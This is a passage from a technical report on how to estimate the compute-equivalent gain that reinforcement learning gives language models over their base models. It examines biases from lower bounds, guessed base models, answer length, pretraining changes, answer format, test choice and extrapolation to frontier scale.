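| Wu and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | parameters and RL method | longest for the smallest | mathematics, pass@1 | falling (calculated) |
| Ord | o1 and o3 | RL compute | raised 10,000-fold | mathematics, pass@1 | no evidence, base scale not varied |

Three rows show the multiple falling as the base model grows, two show it either falling or roughly flat, and one shows it rising. Counting rows is a poor way to settle the question, because several sources of error can create a trend where there is none, and they don't all bias the estimates in the same direction.

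### Lower bounds and the largest untuned model

The shortcut that Davidson and colleagues used gives only a lower bound on the multiple. This bound cannot exceed C_max/C, where C is the base model's compute and C_max is the compute of the largest untuned model available. The limit therefore falls tenfold with every tenfold increase in C, regardless of RL's effect.

InstructGPT shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the true multiple was the same at all three sizes of the model. The shortcut would then have given these bounds (own arithmetic):

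| Tuned model | Bound if the true multiple is 20 | Bound if the true multiple is 1,000 | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | over 4.6 | over 135 | 135 |
| 6B | none | over 29 | 29 |
| 175B | none | none | none |

The multiple is constant in both columns, but it would appear to fall sharply with scale if these bounds were read as estimates. The published figure of "over 130" for the 1.3B model is the highest bound the available models allowed, so it gives no evidence of how a larger model would compare.

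The survey keeps the highest ratio from each benchmark, which makes this problem worse because small tuned models can produce the highest ratios. For example, its ratio of over 220 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser, comes from a 760M-parameter model.

Bounds can also make a constant gain look as if it grows with scale. In another of the survey's examples, researchers added a text search system to models of several sizes. On one dataset, the enhanced 172M model beat a plain 1.5B model and the enhanced 425M model beat a plain 7.5B model, giving lower bounds of about 8 and 17 on the gain. A constant gain of 20 would have produced the same two results (own arithmetic), with the bounds differing only because of the gaps between the available model sizes.

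Fitting a curve to the untuned models removes the limit but makes the result depend on extrapolation. For a model fine-tuned on scientific text, the shortcut gave a bound of 67 on MATH, while a straight line fitted to the untuned models gave 1,700. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the line's estimate to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the line doesn't capture how scores scale. A line fitted to the flat beginning of an S-shaped curve is too shallow, which inflates the multiple. The largest base models need the longest extrapolation, so this error can make the multiple appear to grow with scale.

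### Guessed base models

Developers rarely say which base model a reasoning model came from. Epoch AI paired o3 with GPT-4o but thought it very possible that OpenAI had used GPT-4.1 instead. The choice of base changes the multiple, though not o3's effective compute. If o3's real base had three times the compute of GPT-4o, a reported multiple of 30 should have been 10.

In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI says there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, some of o3's apparent gain from RL would come from the pretraining of a larger model.

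Random errors in estimates of pretraining compute also bias the trend downwards. Overestimating a model's pretraining compute places it too far to the right on a graph of the multiple against compute and makes its multiple too low. Underestimating does the reverse, so models with identical true multiples will appear to lie on a falling line.

Errors in estimated base compute can make a constant compute-equivalent gain appear to shrink with scale, especially when the base models are similar in size. In tests, Epoch AI's inferred compute figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If errors of that size are typical and true base compute typically varies by a factor of two, a constant gain would appear to fall by almost three quarters with every tenfold increase in compute. If base compute varies by a factor of ten, the apparent fall is only about a fifth. Both results are this report's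 own calculations, which treat these factors as standard deviations of log compute. Commercial models released around the same time tend to be similar in scale, so comparing them is a poor way to identify a trend.

### Scores at equal answer lengths

Reasoning models write much more than their base models, and Epoch AI's even split between training and longer thinking did not fully correct for this. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data to compare the models at equal output lengths. It took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

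Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it generated. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He extended the line to the length of the base model's answers and measured how far the base model's score fell below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

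The last column of this table shows what his results would mean if the total multiple were 10 on each test and base scores rose in a straight line with log compute (own arithmetic):

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking | Multiple at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | 2.4 |
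| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.2 |

All three multiples are below the 3.2 implied by an even split, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers than its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. The Mock AIME figure is the least reliable because the base model scores close to zero, where the trend can't stay straight. Ord found that the gain at equal length was still much the smaller part of the total gain when using an S-shaped trend instead.

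The equal-length multiple leaves out part of what RL does. As Ord says, RL also taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and the base model might have gained little from the extra tokens. The ordinary multiple includes this benefit, but the longer reasoning takes more compute for every answer.

The multiple can seem to grow with scale if answer length isn't controlled. Suppose RL gives every base model a multiple of 2 at equal answer length, and each tenfold increase in length triples it. If RL makes a small model's answers 3 times as long and a large model's 30 times as long, their multiples will be 3.4 and 10 (own arithmetic).

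Longer thinking might also benefit larger models more. Davidson and colleagues found that in the original experiments, prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more. But in later data, the benefit clearly grew between 52B and 175B parameters on only one of eight datasets.

A multiple at matched length could be measured as follows:

1. Run a series of base models, and the same models after RL, at several answer lengths.
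2. For each model, fit the score as a function of the average number of tokens, T.
3. Choose a value of T that every model can reach, and read off the base score g(C, T) and the score after RL, h(C, T).
4. Find the compute E at which g(E, T) = h(C, T), and divide it by C.
5. Repeat this at other values of T, in case the trend with scale depends on length.

Base models often stop after a short answer, so large values of T are hard to reach. One solution is to let them use the extra tokens on several attempts and take the most common answer. A larger model also uses more compute to generate the same number of tokens.

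An average length can still hide differences between problems. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model that writes more hasn't necessarily become more expensive, since it may be taking on larger tasks that a person would also charge more to do. Similarly, a stronger base model might have a higher average only because it gets further on hard problems. Matching lengths problem by problem would avoid penalising it for this.

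### Changes in pretraining

Epoch AI's curve ignores progress in pretraining data and methods, which makes it too steep and the multiple too small.

This error could be large for the GPT series. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by common estimates, and GPT-4o used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, slightly less than double. The version of GPT-4o that Epoch AI used came out about 20 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Even at the low end of that range, 20 months of progress would be equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in compute, more than the actual increase. The curve between these two models would then be almost three times too steep (own arithmetic).

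If the curve is too steep by the same proportion everywhere, a constant multiple still looks constant, but any trend looks weaker. For example, if the slope is 50% too high, a multiple that really grows from 10 to 100 appears to grow from 4.6 to 22 (own arithmetic). If software progress has sped up recently, the slope is most overstated for the newest and largest models. Their multiples are then underestimated the most, which makes the multiple seem to shrink with scale.

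The estimate instead overstates the gain from RL if the reasoning model's base benefited from better pretraining but the models on the curve did not, because the improvement is counted as part of that gain. Anthropic may have improved the pretraining of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base, in which case the true gain from RL is even smaller than Ord's estimates.

Reasoning text in the pretraining data causes a different problem, because the base model has already learned some of what RL would teach. DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from an earlier reasoning model, is the clearest example. Epoch AI also describes a general shift from largely unfiltered web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at particular tasks.

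Suppose that reasoning text in the pretraining data and RL together are equivalent to 10 times as much pretraining compute, and that the text alone is equivalent to 4 times as much. RL on a base model already trained on that text will then show a multiple of only 2.5. Adding reasoning text to the pretraining data could therefore make the multiple for RL fall between generations of base models, even if scale had no effect. Researchers could check this by pretraining two versions of each base model, one with reasoning text and one without.

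The chess experiment avoids this problem because its models were first trained on written-out reasoning during SFT. This may partly explain why it is the only study in the table with a rising multiple, though its task and wide range of compute are also unusual.

### Answer format

When RL teaches a model the expected answer format, the higher score can look like better reasoning. Small base models probably have the most to learn about format, so this error inflates their compute-equivalent gains the most and makes the gain seem to shrink with scale.

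Solved examples in the prompt, a short period of SFT on the answer format, and a more tolerant checker all reduce the problem. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* counts mathematically equivalent answers as correct, so a model doesn't lose credit for writing a fraction as a decimal. One of its experiments rewarded a 3B model for the form of its answers as well as their correctness. The best accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.8% when only the final answer counted. With 500 test problems, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so it had little left to learn about format. The same reward might make a large difference to an untuned base model.

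### Differences between tasks

The multiple depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI, for example, found essentially no gain from reasoning on roughly 10% of benchmarks. It found little or no gain on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction, but gains of more than 5 percentage points on most other benchmarks.

Epoch AI suggests that RL helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer and where developers have tried hardest to improve performance. RL may also help less on tasks with images, but the pattern isn't consistent. Reasoning models did notably better on another test that uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks probably overstate the gain on ordinary work, since they favor closed questions with checkable answers.

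Differences between tests can easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the compute-equivalent gain differs fourfold between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond. If effective compute grew in proportion to C^1.1, where C is the base model's compute, C would have to increase a millionfold to change the gain by as much (own arithmetic).

OpenAI's models had a higher multiple on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the reverse was true for Anthropic's. A researcher with results from only one of these tests for each developer could therefore find a trend in either direction. Averaging over many tests helps only if every base model is evaluated on the same ones.

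### A partly controlled comparison

A better experiment would vary the base model's pretraining compute while controlling RL compute and answer length. None of the studies in the table does all of this. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (July 2026) comes fairly close. It applied RL to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters with approximately equal RL compute, and limited every answer to 2,048 tokens.

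The paper doesn't calculate a compute multiple. Its models were already instruction-tuned before RL, which updated only a small set of added parameters. A limit on output length doesn't make the models' output lengths equal, since one model may reach the limit far more often than another.

The study shows that equal RL compute is not enough for a fair comparison, because the best way to divide the budget depended on both the model and the measure. In the 3B experiments, accuracy on mathematics tests was often highest at the setting with the most updates, while scores from a separate model that graded the reasoning were often highest at a setting with fewer. If researchers used a single setting for all model sizes, the trend with scale could depend on which setting they chose.

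### The gap between small experiments and frontier models

The largest pretraining run in the chess experiment used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-4o used almost 600,000 times as much, or about 5.8 orders of magnitude more. If each of the two slopes in the slope test were uncertain by 10%, the predicted multiple at GPT-4o's scale would be uncertain by a factor of about 6.5 in either direction, even if both lines stayed straight up to that scale (own arithmetic).

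Language-model experiments have come much closer to frontier models in pretraining compute than in RL compute. Tan and colleagues' largest model had about a fifth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but their longest RL runs used on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/6,000 of the estimated RL compute for DeepSeek-R1 (own arithmetic). An extrapolation to frontier models would have to extend both pretraining and RL compute.

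Research on RL in video games gives some idea of what a reliable extrapolation requires. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two games without pretraining. They fitted scaling laws to small training runs and tested the predictions on larger ones.

In one study of two games, researchers tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four model sizes for every compute budget, then predicted the best settings for a run ten times larger. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game and 63.5 in the other, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found by direct search. Researchers seldom tune this thoroughly at every size when they study RL on language models. If they choose settings on small models and reuse them on large ones, the compute-equivalent gain may seem to shrink with scale simply because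 the large models were badly tuned.

Zheng and colleagues also needed a measure that changed smoothly with compute, because average game scores didn't extrapolate well. They got better predictions by comparing agents in pairs on the same game levels and converting the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The rating rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the compute would do better on roughly 80% of levels (own arithmetic).

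Rescaling the scores can change the predicted multiple when one of the curves has to be extrapolated, because a line that is straight in Elo may be curved in percentage points. It doesn't change the multiple when both curves have been measured.

One test is also unlikely to cover the whole range. If scores rise by one logit for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 tenfold increases, or 2.2 if scores rise twice as fast (own arithmetic). Researchers would probably need several overlapping tests to cover the range from chess-sized experiments to frontier models, and would have to give some models two tests to join the results. The RL problems would have to get harder too. *IsoCompute Playbook* reports that scaling in RL depends on how the base model interacts with its training problems, as well as on total compute.

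Zheng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 100. In one game, they left the smallest budget out of some fits because it didn't follow the trend. The best model size generally increased with compute but fell over part of the range. They also argue that some RL tasks may have no scaling law.

Language models may have a similar break in the trend. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, but is likely to be very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, the compute-equivalent gain stays near one until the base model is good enough to learn from RL, then rises. Experiments below that scale would miss the rise, and experiments just above it could show rapid growth that doesn't continue at larger scales.
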